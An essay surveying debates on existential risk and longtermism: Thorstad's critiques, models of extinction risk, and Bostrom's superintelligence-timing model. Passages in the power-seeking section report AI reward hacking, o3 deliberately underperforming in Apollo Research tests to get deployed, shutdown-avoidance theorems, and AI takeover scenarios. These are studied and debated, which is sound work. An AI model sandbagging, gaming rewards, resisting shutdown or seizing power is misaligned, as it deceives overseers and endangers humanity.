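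AI also has an unusually high chance of doing permanent damage. After a pandemic or a nuclear war ends, any survivors can try to rebuild, but an AI system that had taken control could keep defending its position against the remaining humans. Ord compares humans in that situation to blackbirds and orangutans today, whose future depends on human decisions because humans are more intelligent. In the terms of the earlier example, r for an AI takeover could be close to 1.

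Unlike an asteroid, AI is also a possible route to the best futures, so avoiding it could mean losing those futures. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence could advise us on policy and speed up work on defences against other dangers. He thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, both for this help and because we would have to face its risks at some point anyway.

That seems to conflict with his argument for safety over speed, but the two can be compared numerically. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to roughly 7% per century, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove all those dangers immediately, delaying it for ten years would add only about 0.7 percentage points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.3%, and harmful if it left AI no safer. This calculation leaves out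 people who would die waiting for medical advances, whose deaths weigh heavily in calculations that count only people alive today.

### Doubts about power-seeking AI

Much of the case for a high AI estimate depends on the claim that advanced systems will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper from June 2026, disputes it. He starts from a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who holds that the following will be true by 2070:

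1. Building powerful AI agents will be possible and affordable.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Defenders of the argument usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts this but denies that it is enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. We would also need to show that many AI agents would want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

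The usual evidence comes from training failures. One system learned to put a bucket over its head so that it no longer saw the tomatoes it was supposed to water. Another, trained to open chests, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad thinks these systems are too simple for us to learn much about superintelligence from them. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up a search for a cure for cancer. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

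Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that try to maximise a reward. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose between two other states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. The proportion of assignments that favour staying on grows as the agent gets more options besides shutdown.

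Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. He also imagines Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting shows that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. Either developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland or, as he prefers to conclude, counting the possible rewards is a poor guide to what a real agent would do. There are far more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her. Likewise, training doesn't pick an AI's values at random.

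This is a good objection to the theorem, but his evidence from language models is weaker. Ord had already accepted that such models learn a great deal about human values from what they read, and he thought the remaining problem was to make them *care*. A sensible answer to a question about tumours shows that a model can identify what people find acceptable, but not how it would act when something else was at stake. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord describes tests of the model o3 by the safety group Apollo Research, working with OpenAI. The testers told the model that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it did too well on a task, and its written reasoning shows that it then did badly on purpose. This is deception in the service of a goal, though it is still very far from an attempt to take over the world.

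The other reply is that the argument for acting doesn't require proof. Bostrom counted a danger as an existential risk if we can't be sure it *won't* destroy us, and held that even a total risk of about 1% would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake. Thorstad thinks that governments and donors who devote this much attention to AI should have correspondingly strong arguments. His paper gives a reason to lower an estimate that relied on instrumental convergence, but it doesn't supply a new estimate. Someone who cut Ord's figure for AI from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 would no longer have a reason to rank AI above nuclear war on probability alone. They might still give AI great weight if they thought the future was valuable enough.

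### Whether anyone loses by not existing

All these comparisons depend on the claim that a life that never happens is a loss, which a simple person-affecting view denies. A related objection is that we can't wrong someone who never exists.

A defender of the total view can agree that people who never exist are not victims. On that view, their absence still makes the world worse, because the world contains less good than it might have. The argument for reducing existential risk depends only on this claim about the world, not on whether we can wrong the unborn.

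Person-affecting views, on which every loss must have a victim, face a different difficulty. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it leads to an entirely different set of people. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom observes that our present actions will typically make no future people better or worse off. On a person-affecting view, we then have no general reason to act for the sake of the far future.

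A totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years makes none of its later subjects worse off if their lives are just worth living and they would not have existed without it. A simple person-affecting view would therefore not count the regime as a loss, just as it would not count extinction as one. Few people would accept that, but they could still reject the total view. They can believe that it is worse for a million people to live badly than for a million different people to live well, without believing that an empty world would be bad.

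The ranking depends less on how much an unborn life counts than on whether it counts at all. If disaster A's survivors are certain to recover and 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, disaster B is still worse as long as preventing a life is at least one thirteen-thousandth as bad as a death. Someone who gave the total view a 1% chance of being right might reach the same ranking by multiplying that 1% by the number of lives. But philosophers disagree about whether we should weigh ethical theories by their probability, as we would the outcomes of a bet, and doing so gives great weight to whichever theory has the largest numbers.

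### Reasons for survival without the total view

Ord doesn't want the case for survival to depend on the total view, so *The Precipice* gives several other reasons. An existential catastrophe would do terrible harm to people alive at the time. It would also break a partnership between generations, because we inherited the work of about 100 billion people and can reciprocate only by passing it on. Ord also argues that a civilisation that gambles with its own survival lacks prudence and patience, like a reckless teenager. And if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, our extinction would leave nobody to understand it or act morally within it.

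These reasons may explain why someone would think humanity's end is worse than eight billion separate deaths, but not how much worse. For B to be worse than an A that humanity is certain to survive, the end of humanity would have to be about 100 times as bad as all the deaths it involves. Counting future people, as the total view does, easily gives a figure that high. Someone who relies on our debt to the past, or on our place in the universe, has to decide whether those things matter that much. A person could reasonably find them very important and still give priority to A.

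The difference matters less for a danger as likely as Ord thinks AI is. A 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone alive would be an emergency on almost any moral view. Ord's 1 in 10 also includes outcomes in which people lose control but survive, so it isn't the chance that everyone dies. The number of future people matters most for the risks at the low end of his list, where the chance of disaster is small.

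### Duties to people alive now

Putting existential risk first can mean giving less help to people who need it today. Thorstad notes that longtermists' arguments affect how much priority we give to poverty, global health and climate change, and that doubts about speculative dangers make those causes more attractive. In 2002, Bostrom was rather dismissive of the alternatives. He warned against spreading moral effort across "feel-good projects", and wrote that from the perspective of humanity as a whole, the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

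Bostrom's 2003 essay is more even-handed about people who don't accept the total view. If we count only people alive today, and assume they won't live to enjoy the settlement of space, each would lose about 40 years of life on average in a sudden extinction. Bostrom puts that loss in the same broad range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. He concludes that someone who counts only people alive today should treat existential risk as very important but not as the only priority, and should look at where they could do the most good.

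A contractualist would question the arithmetic. Contractualists hold that an action is right if we could justify it to each person it affects, and that small benefits to many people can't simply add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. A child with malaria has a strong claim on someone who could pay for the treatment. Spending the money on AI research instead might raise a possible person's chance of existing in the year 10,000 by a tiny fraction, but that person has a very weak claim or none. Bostrom's argument explicitly assumes that value adds up across people, so it gives a contractualist no reason to abandon this view.

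The same measures can often help people now and reduce existential risk. Bostrom thought that monitoring epidemics and stockpiling antidotes would probably be worth the money even without existential risk. Ord makes the same point about air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light in offices and schools, which would reduce colds and flu now and slow an engineered virus later.

The conflict becomes much harder to avoid when protecting the future means harming people today. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a country that refuses to regulate a technology which will soon let almost anyone destroy the biosphere. If persuasion failed, he thought other countries would have a responsibility to use force, even if the country had not attacked anyone. He said they should use no more force than necessary and might owe its people compensation. But those limits come from ordinary morality. If 10¹⁶ lives are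 at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive.

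## Mathematical models of what preventing extinction is worth

A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth ten billion lives only if surviving the present danger secures all 10¹⁶ future lives. But later generations will face their own dangers, and a civilisation that survives this century but dies out in the next gains very little. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad includes these later dangers in a series of models and concludes that people who think extinction is likely have less reason than others to see preventing it as astronomically valuable. He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, so he disagrees with longtermists about arithmetic and prediction.

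### The same risk in every century

Thorstad takes his starting model from Ord. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and that each carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, survives this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up v for each century, weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives the expected value of the future:

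V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the entire future is worth only four centuries like this one, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave every later century as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century, worth v, and the future after it, which is again worth V. Since v + V comes to v ÷ r, the cut is worth:

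f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half the value of a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Removing the risk entirely is worth only one century's value.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk per century, r, doubles, the cut is twice as likely to save us, but every later century is also twice as dangerous, so the future it saves is worth half as much. A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off this century's risk is worth 0.05 centuries if the risk is always 20%, and 0.5 centuries if it is always 2%.

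Although a century of human life is very valuable, an action that cut this century's extinction risk by a trillionth would be worth only a trillionth of that value. If a century contains 11 billion lives, that is about a hundredth of one life. Helping a few people out of poverty could easily do more good.

### Growing value and longer protection

Later centuries might be worth more than ours because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. The tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as this one if value grows linearly, 100 times as much if it grows with the square of time, and 1,000 times as much if it grows with the cube. We would expect roughly cubic growth from a civilisation that settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries like ours.

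| How value grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Square | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cube | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth can produce astronomical values, but mainly for people who think extinction risk is low. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, so most of the growth would probably never happen.

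Making protection last longer doesn't help much either. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N centuries. Cutting the risk in every century by 10%, from 20% to 18%, would gain five-ninths of a century. A permanent 90% cut, to 2%, would be worth 45 centuries. The value becomes enormous only as the risk in all future centuries gets close to zero, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that would achieve that.

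### If the danger passes

Astronomical value returns if risk is high now but will soon be very low. This is the time of perils hypothesis, and the name comes from Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century, as Ord estimates, and 1 in 10,000 in every century after that. Anyone who survives this century can expect about 10,000 centuries, counting this one. A 1% relative cut in today's risk is then worth:

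0.01 × 1/6 × 10,000 ≈ 17 centuries

With a constant risk, the same cut would be worth 0.01 centuries, about 1,700 times less. When this century's risk has no effect on how long humanity lasts afterwards, it no longer cancels out, so doubling it would double the value of the cut, as most people would expect.

The period of danger has to be short, though. If it lasts N centuries, and the safe future after it is worth S, Thorstad's formula for the value of the cut is:

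f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The term with S contains nearly all the potential value, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. The formula gives the following values for a 1% cut in a risk of 1 in 6, again in centuries like ours.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1 in 100 | Later risk of 1 in 1,000 | Later risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.17 | 1.7 | 17 |
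| 5 centuries | 0.09 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 10 centuries | 0.04 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 centuries | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do almost anything to get through it. The other will be safe only after a year, will almost certainly die before then, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

### Reasons to expect safer centuries

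People who think risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall.

Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle space, because a single disaster could destroy a species that lives on one planet. Thorstad agrees that this would help with asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up only a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. "A few stubborn Martian colonists" would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, and people could carry an engineered virus to Mars. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning before a disaster reached them, but building them would take thousands of years. By then the dangerous period would have lasted too long for a cut in extinction risk to be worth much.

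Another hope is that humanity will outgrow the recklessness that worries Ord and become wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail and examines two of the virtues involved, unity and patience. A country with 5% of the world's population bears about a twentieth of the harm from extinction, so a world government would have at most about 20 times as much reason to prevent it. But reducing the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 means cutting it by a factor of about 1,700. Unity could still reduce risk by much more than a factor of 20 if most of the danger comes from rivalry between states. On patience, Thorstad notes that some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

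Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments comes from a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, while most pessimists worry about technology. He also objects that safety research can be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires society to divide its resources in the best possible way, but each country would prefer to let others pay for protection.

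The reason most relevant to AI is that a superintelligence might protect us. Bostrom has suggested that a single decision-maker with enough power could manage all the other dangers. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because he thinks the questions it raises about AI are too difficult to settle in one paper, although it is the only proposal here that could plausibly end the dangerous period within a century. One difficulty is that AI accounts for more than half of the total risk Ord estimates, so building such a system may be the most dangerous step. Another is that a system strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also lock in bad rulers or bad values, and that future would count as a success in a model that gives every surviving century the same value.

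A longtermist doesn't have to be confident in any of these arguments. If there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to 1 in 10,000 after this century, that chance alone makes the 1% cut worth about 0.17 centuries, which is 17 times its value under constant risk. If there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to one in a million, the cut is worth about 17 centuries. Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is very improbable, not just unproven, to remove most of this value.

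### Thorstad's three mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom claimed that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸. Those 10¹⁶ lives would be spread over ten million centuries. If the risk were constant, it would have to stay below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. Thorstad thinks talking about the total risk over this period makes a huge task look small. We can reduce the risk in our century, but we have little control over what people do in the millionth century from now.

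In the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replied that the action Bostrom was valuing doesn't have to make later centuries safe, as long as there is some chance they will be safe anyway. The nautilus and its relatives have survived for about 500 million years, so very low levels of risk occur in nature. Ord suggested that even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching such a level would be enough, though his own estimate was much higher. But a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁶ lives is only 10¹⁰ expected lives, so Bostrom's tiny cut in risk would save 100 lives, not the 100 million he calculated. To get back to 100 million, Ord needs either a high chance of lasting safety or some chance of the much larger futures in space.

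Thorstad next challenges a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, and assumed that without a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But a world saved from a pandemic can still be destroyed by something else. Assuming a total risk of 20% per century, Thorstad corrects the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

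Background risk also has to be high for this correction to matter much. If the total risk is 1% per century and the money reduces biological risk permanently, Thorstad's corrected cost is back to $18 to $50. Ord defended the original estimate, arguing that a million years is a typical lifespan for a species and that permanently high risk is the more contentious assumption. He added that a 1 in 400 chance of humanity lasting as long as the nautilus would make a million years an underestimate. But he agreed that constant high risk would reduce the value of prevention from "overwhelming" to "just large", and noted that he had made much the same point in *The Precipice*.

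The third correction concerns births. Estimates of future lives usually assume that people will fill whatever space they have, but fertility is falling in most of the world. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which births settle at 1.66 per woman. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no extinction risk. Extinction would then prevent far fewer lives than longtermists suppose, and raising birth rates could matter more than preventing extinction. Thorstad doubts that high-fertility groups or new technology will reverse the decline, since fertility is falling in those groups too and earlier technology, such as washing machines, didn't reverse it. But a projection that runs until humanity disappears assumes that nobody changes course for many centuries. Digital populations might also grow in a completely different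 way. Ord thinks that adding a scenario of permanent decline would barely change the expected number of lives, because most of that number comes from scenarios with large populations.

Ord also objected to the word "mistakes", because he thought Thorstad had chosen different assumptions about the future rather than found errors in anyone's mathematics. They disagree mostly about how likely risk is to fall.

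### Comparing survival with other lasting changes

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve whose height is the value of humanity at each moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. Reducing a near-term extinction risk scales up the expected area. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%.

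This gives the same answers as Thorstad's models. If the risk this century is 1 in 6, a 1% relative cut raises the chance of survival from 83.3% to 83.5%, which increases the expected value of the future by 0.2%. With constant risk, the future is worth five centuries, so the cut adds 0.01 centuries. In the time of perils example, the future is worth about 8,300 centuries, so the cut adds about 17.

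Making every future moment 0.2% better would also change the whole curve, and would be worth exactly as much as that cut in risk. But Ord warns that such an improvement counts in full only if it would never have happened otherwise. Someone who makes a scientific discovery ten years early gives the world only ten extra years of benefit. We can be more confident that preventing extinction makes a permanent difference, because nobody can reverse extinction.

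The case for speeding up progress is much weaker than the case for preventing extinction. If humanity reaches every stage of its development one year early and still ends on the same date, it swaps a year at today's level for an extra year at its final level. This gain doesn't grow with the length of the future, so Ord, like Bostrom, finds that even a small improvement in our chance of survival is usually worth more. If faster progress also brings the end forward by a year, we lose a year. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that the general case for advancing progress is weak because we know so little about whether it would bring the end forward.

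### When effects fade

Something may later undo a change that looks permanent. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) models this as a constant yearly rate, r, of events that would make our action irrelevant. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation we saved. Or, if we had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved or arrived from space and taken our place. After t years, the chance that our action still makes a difference is e^(−rt).

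Tarsney compares spending $1 million on global health programmes, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. He assumes, very cautiously, that if everyone on Earth worked only on reducing this risk for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. The money would buy about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion.

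If humanity stays on Earth, and life there continues to be worth six billion healthy years annually, the expected benefit is roughly:

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion ÷ r healthy years

This is more than 10,000 only if r is below about 1 in 80 million per year. If humanity instead starts spreading to other stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light and with 300 million people per star, r only has to be below about 1 in 7,400. A constant extinction risk of 1 in 6 per century is about 1 in 550 per year, which is too high in both cases. Thorstad gets a stricter limit for the space settlement case, about 1 in 70,000, by assuming that each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone leaves to settle another star.

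But these thresholds depend heavily on how much a given amount of money reduces the risk. Tarsney also considers a case in which $1 million raises the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion and a civilisation that stays in the Solar System produces 100 times as much value as today's. In that case, reducing extinction risk is the better choice if r is below 0.6% per year, which it would be even if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century forever. So a longtermist who can show that prevention is cheap can answer Thorstad without having to show that the future will be safe.

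Tarsney's main reply to the problem of fading effects is that nobody should rely on a single value of r. He thinks it would be overconfident to give large-scale space settlement less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. He thinks the same about giving less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is at most one in a million per year if settlement happens. Those two small chances are enough to make reducing extinction risk about 47 times better than the health programmes. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of vast digital populations raises that to about 160 billion times. How far ahead this value lies also depends on r. When r is 1 in 100,000 per year, about 99% of the value arrives within a million years, so a longtermist would have little reason to think about billions of years.

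### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Tarsney is uneasy about the last step because the money has only a 1 in 50 trillion chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, and most of the expected value then depends on further unlikely assumptions. He thinks the chance that everything goes right could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Most people would rather save about 330 lives with near certainty, as the health programmes would for the same money. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else.

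This example involves two kinds of small probability, and only the second seems especially troubling. The first is the chance that one person's contribution makes the difference. One donor has almost no chance of preventing extinction, but everyone working together might have a good chance, just as millions of voters together decide an election even though a single vote very rarely does. The second is the chance that digital minds can be happy, or that a civilisation can last for a billion years. Cooperation doesn't make either more likely, and if they are impossible, everyone who acted for their sake has failed.

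Tarsney suggests measuring how much a choice depends on extreme outcomes by removing the best and worst possibilities, up to some small probability, and checking whether the recommendation changes. On his more sceptical assumptions, removing a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ would reverse the recommendation. Someone who thought that $1 million could buy a 1 in 10 million improvement, and that space settlement and lasting safety were both more likely than not, might have to remove 10⁻⁸ or more to reverse it. On Tarsney's own view of when we may ignore small probabilities, this is a borderline case.

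Ignoring small chances is hard to defend as a general rule. Suppose we can save 1,000 lives for certain. Most people would give up 1% of that chance to save 10,000 lives instead, and would keep accepting trades of the same kind. After 1,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000. Someone who rejects the final gamble has to say where the trades went wrong, even though each one looked like a large improvement. Hayden Wilkinson has defended expected value against the charge of fanaticism, while Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas discuss arguments on both sides. One way to avoid the gamble is to suppose that value has an upper limit, so that no prize is large enough to justify every gamble.

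Ord thought this would have been a better objection for Thorstad to make. He suggested that the longtermist estimates may be roughly correct as averages, but that much of their value comes from unlikely futures that last an extremely long time. A better estimate of r would not settle whether such an average should guide our decisions, because that is a question about rationality.

### Where the calculations stop

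The models rule out some combinations of beliefs. Someone who thinks that extinction risk will stay at 1 in 6 per century, and that each century is worth about the same, can't consistently think that reducing this century's risk has astronomical value. They could think so if they gave lasting safety even a modest chance and judged actions by their expected value.

We can't work out from the models how large that chance is. We have no record of other civilisations with our technology, and Tarsney notes that forecasts of politics and the economy get markedly less accurate within a few years. Thorstad adds that if earlier estimates left out three important factors, they have probably left out others. Some of those could either raise or lower the estimates. For instance, all of his models treat an existential catastrophe as extinction, so they leave out futures in which people survive under a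 permanent tyranny.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also allows that some measures to reduce extinction risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today. A 1% relative cut in a 1 in 6 chance that eight billion people will die would save about 13 million of them in expectation, whatever happens in later centuries.

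## Models that count only people alive today

Those 13 million people are already alive, so even someone who gives no weight to future generations has a reason to prevent extinction. But delay does much more harm if only people alive today count. On the total view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point can justify a delay of ten million years. Everyone alive today would die during a delay of even 150 years, unless medicine could stop ageing first.

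### Forty years each, or a share in the future

*Astronomical Waste* estimates that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive today, assuming that none of them will live to enjoy the settlement of space. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some of them will, since technological forecasts have a poor record and medicine might learn to reverse ageing. The value of that chance depends on what a person could do with vast resources. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but future technology might turn resources into longer life and greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why further gains in these must be worth less and less. If they aren't, a 1% chance of a billion good years is worth ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 in the original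 estimate.

Someone who counts only people alive today wants both humanity and those people to survive. These aims can conflict, so that person has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) quantifies that choice. The working paper deliberately excludes future generations and leaves an analysis of their interests for later. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who could die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could cure disease and ageing might prevent most such deaths.

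The first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, an average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

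(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

This model assigns a failed launch a value of zero. Bostrom notes that if misaligned AI left some people alive, the tolerable chance of misalignment would be even higher. Commenters on LessWrong raised the possibility that failure could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to dominate everyone else forever. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the 1,400 years after a success would be good, the 97% limit would drop to just under 49%.

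### How long to wait

In practice, people could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p* the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. A launch after *t* years gives people alive today an expected remaining life of:

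*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p* e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first part is the years they live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The formula gives a target of 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years to reach. At that point, another year of work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have survived the launch, so those deaths would lower the overall survival rate by about the same amount. The table applies the formula to three launch dates.

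| Launch | Chance that someone alive today lives to see it | Risk that it kills everyone | Expected years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 79% | 18.6% | 910 |
| After 50 years | 29% | 0.3% | 430 |

The figure of 1,400 years, which some readers called arbitrary, matters much less here than in the first model. Replacing it with a million years would shorten the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because once success is worth far more than an ordinary lifetime, the best delay depends almost entirely on the chance of success.

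Launching after 50 years would be much safer for humanity, but it would give people alive today less than half as many expected years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities) with the other existential risks that build up while we wait. Ord's estimates for existential risks other than AI add up to about 0.07 percentage points a year. If we use that figure in the example above, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 41 years, until the risk from AI was 0.7%, instead of 9.4 years.

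The gap widens when safety research is slow. If it cut the risk by only 1% a year, people alive today would do best to launch immediately at 50% risk, while someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 200 years. Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole, and that people who care about their own survival should accept more risk.

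### Discounting, quality of life and diminishing returns

Bostrom then changes what a year of life is worth. The delays in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume an initial risk of 50%. The first row follows from the same assumptions. Each column keeps the changes from the columns before it.

| | Life-years only | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Life after launch twice as good | Diminishing returns to more life |
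|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | 97% | 44% | 72% | 61% |
| Best delay if safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| By 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| By 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| By 90% a year | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

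Discounting changes the first row most. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. The 1,400 years are then worth less than twice the 40 years people would lose, so the 97% limit holds only for someone who values a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one next year.

Better lives after the launch make waiting less attractive, but even making them thousands of times better wouldn't change the best launch date much, because people would still want to reduce the risk of never reaching them. Diminishing returns from extra years of life favour caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, which suggests that an extra decade means less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. With all these changes, and safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to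 launch is still when the chance of killing everyone is about one in five.

The best delay also depends on when safety research works fastest. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, that system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it is built. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause between building the system and launching it is 1.3 years. If developers could also build the system sooner, the best plan would be to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years.

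Safety tests would help developers decide how long that pause should last. In the same scenario, if developers didn't know how dangerous the system was, letting them respond to imperfect tests would lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%.

Medical progress from other sources would justify a longer wait. If death rates fell to those of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as the system existed, the best pause in the 50% case would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. Some LessWrong commenters thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely such progress is, instead of treating it as a variation. The complaint is reasonable, since much of the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence being the only way to avoid death from ageing.

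### Wealth compared with longer life

Superintelligence could also make people much richer, but wealth alone justifies far less risk than longer life does. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who can use AI to speed up economic growth, but each year of use carries the same risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

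Suppose, for example, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone, and can be switched off at any time without losing the gains. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the 10% gain in consumption outweighs the 1% risk of death, which it does as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in it. Suppose this ratio is six today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra purchase.

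If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a total risk of about 4%.

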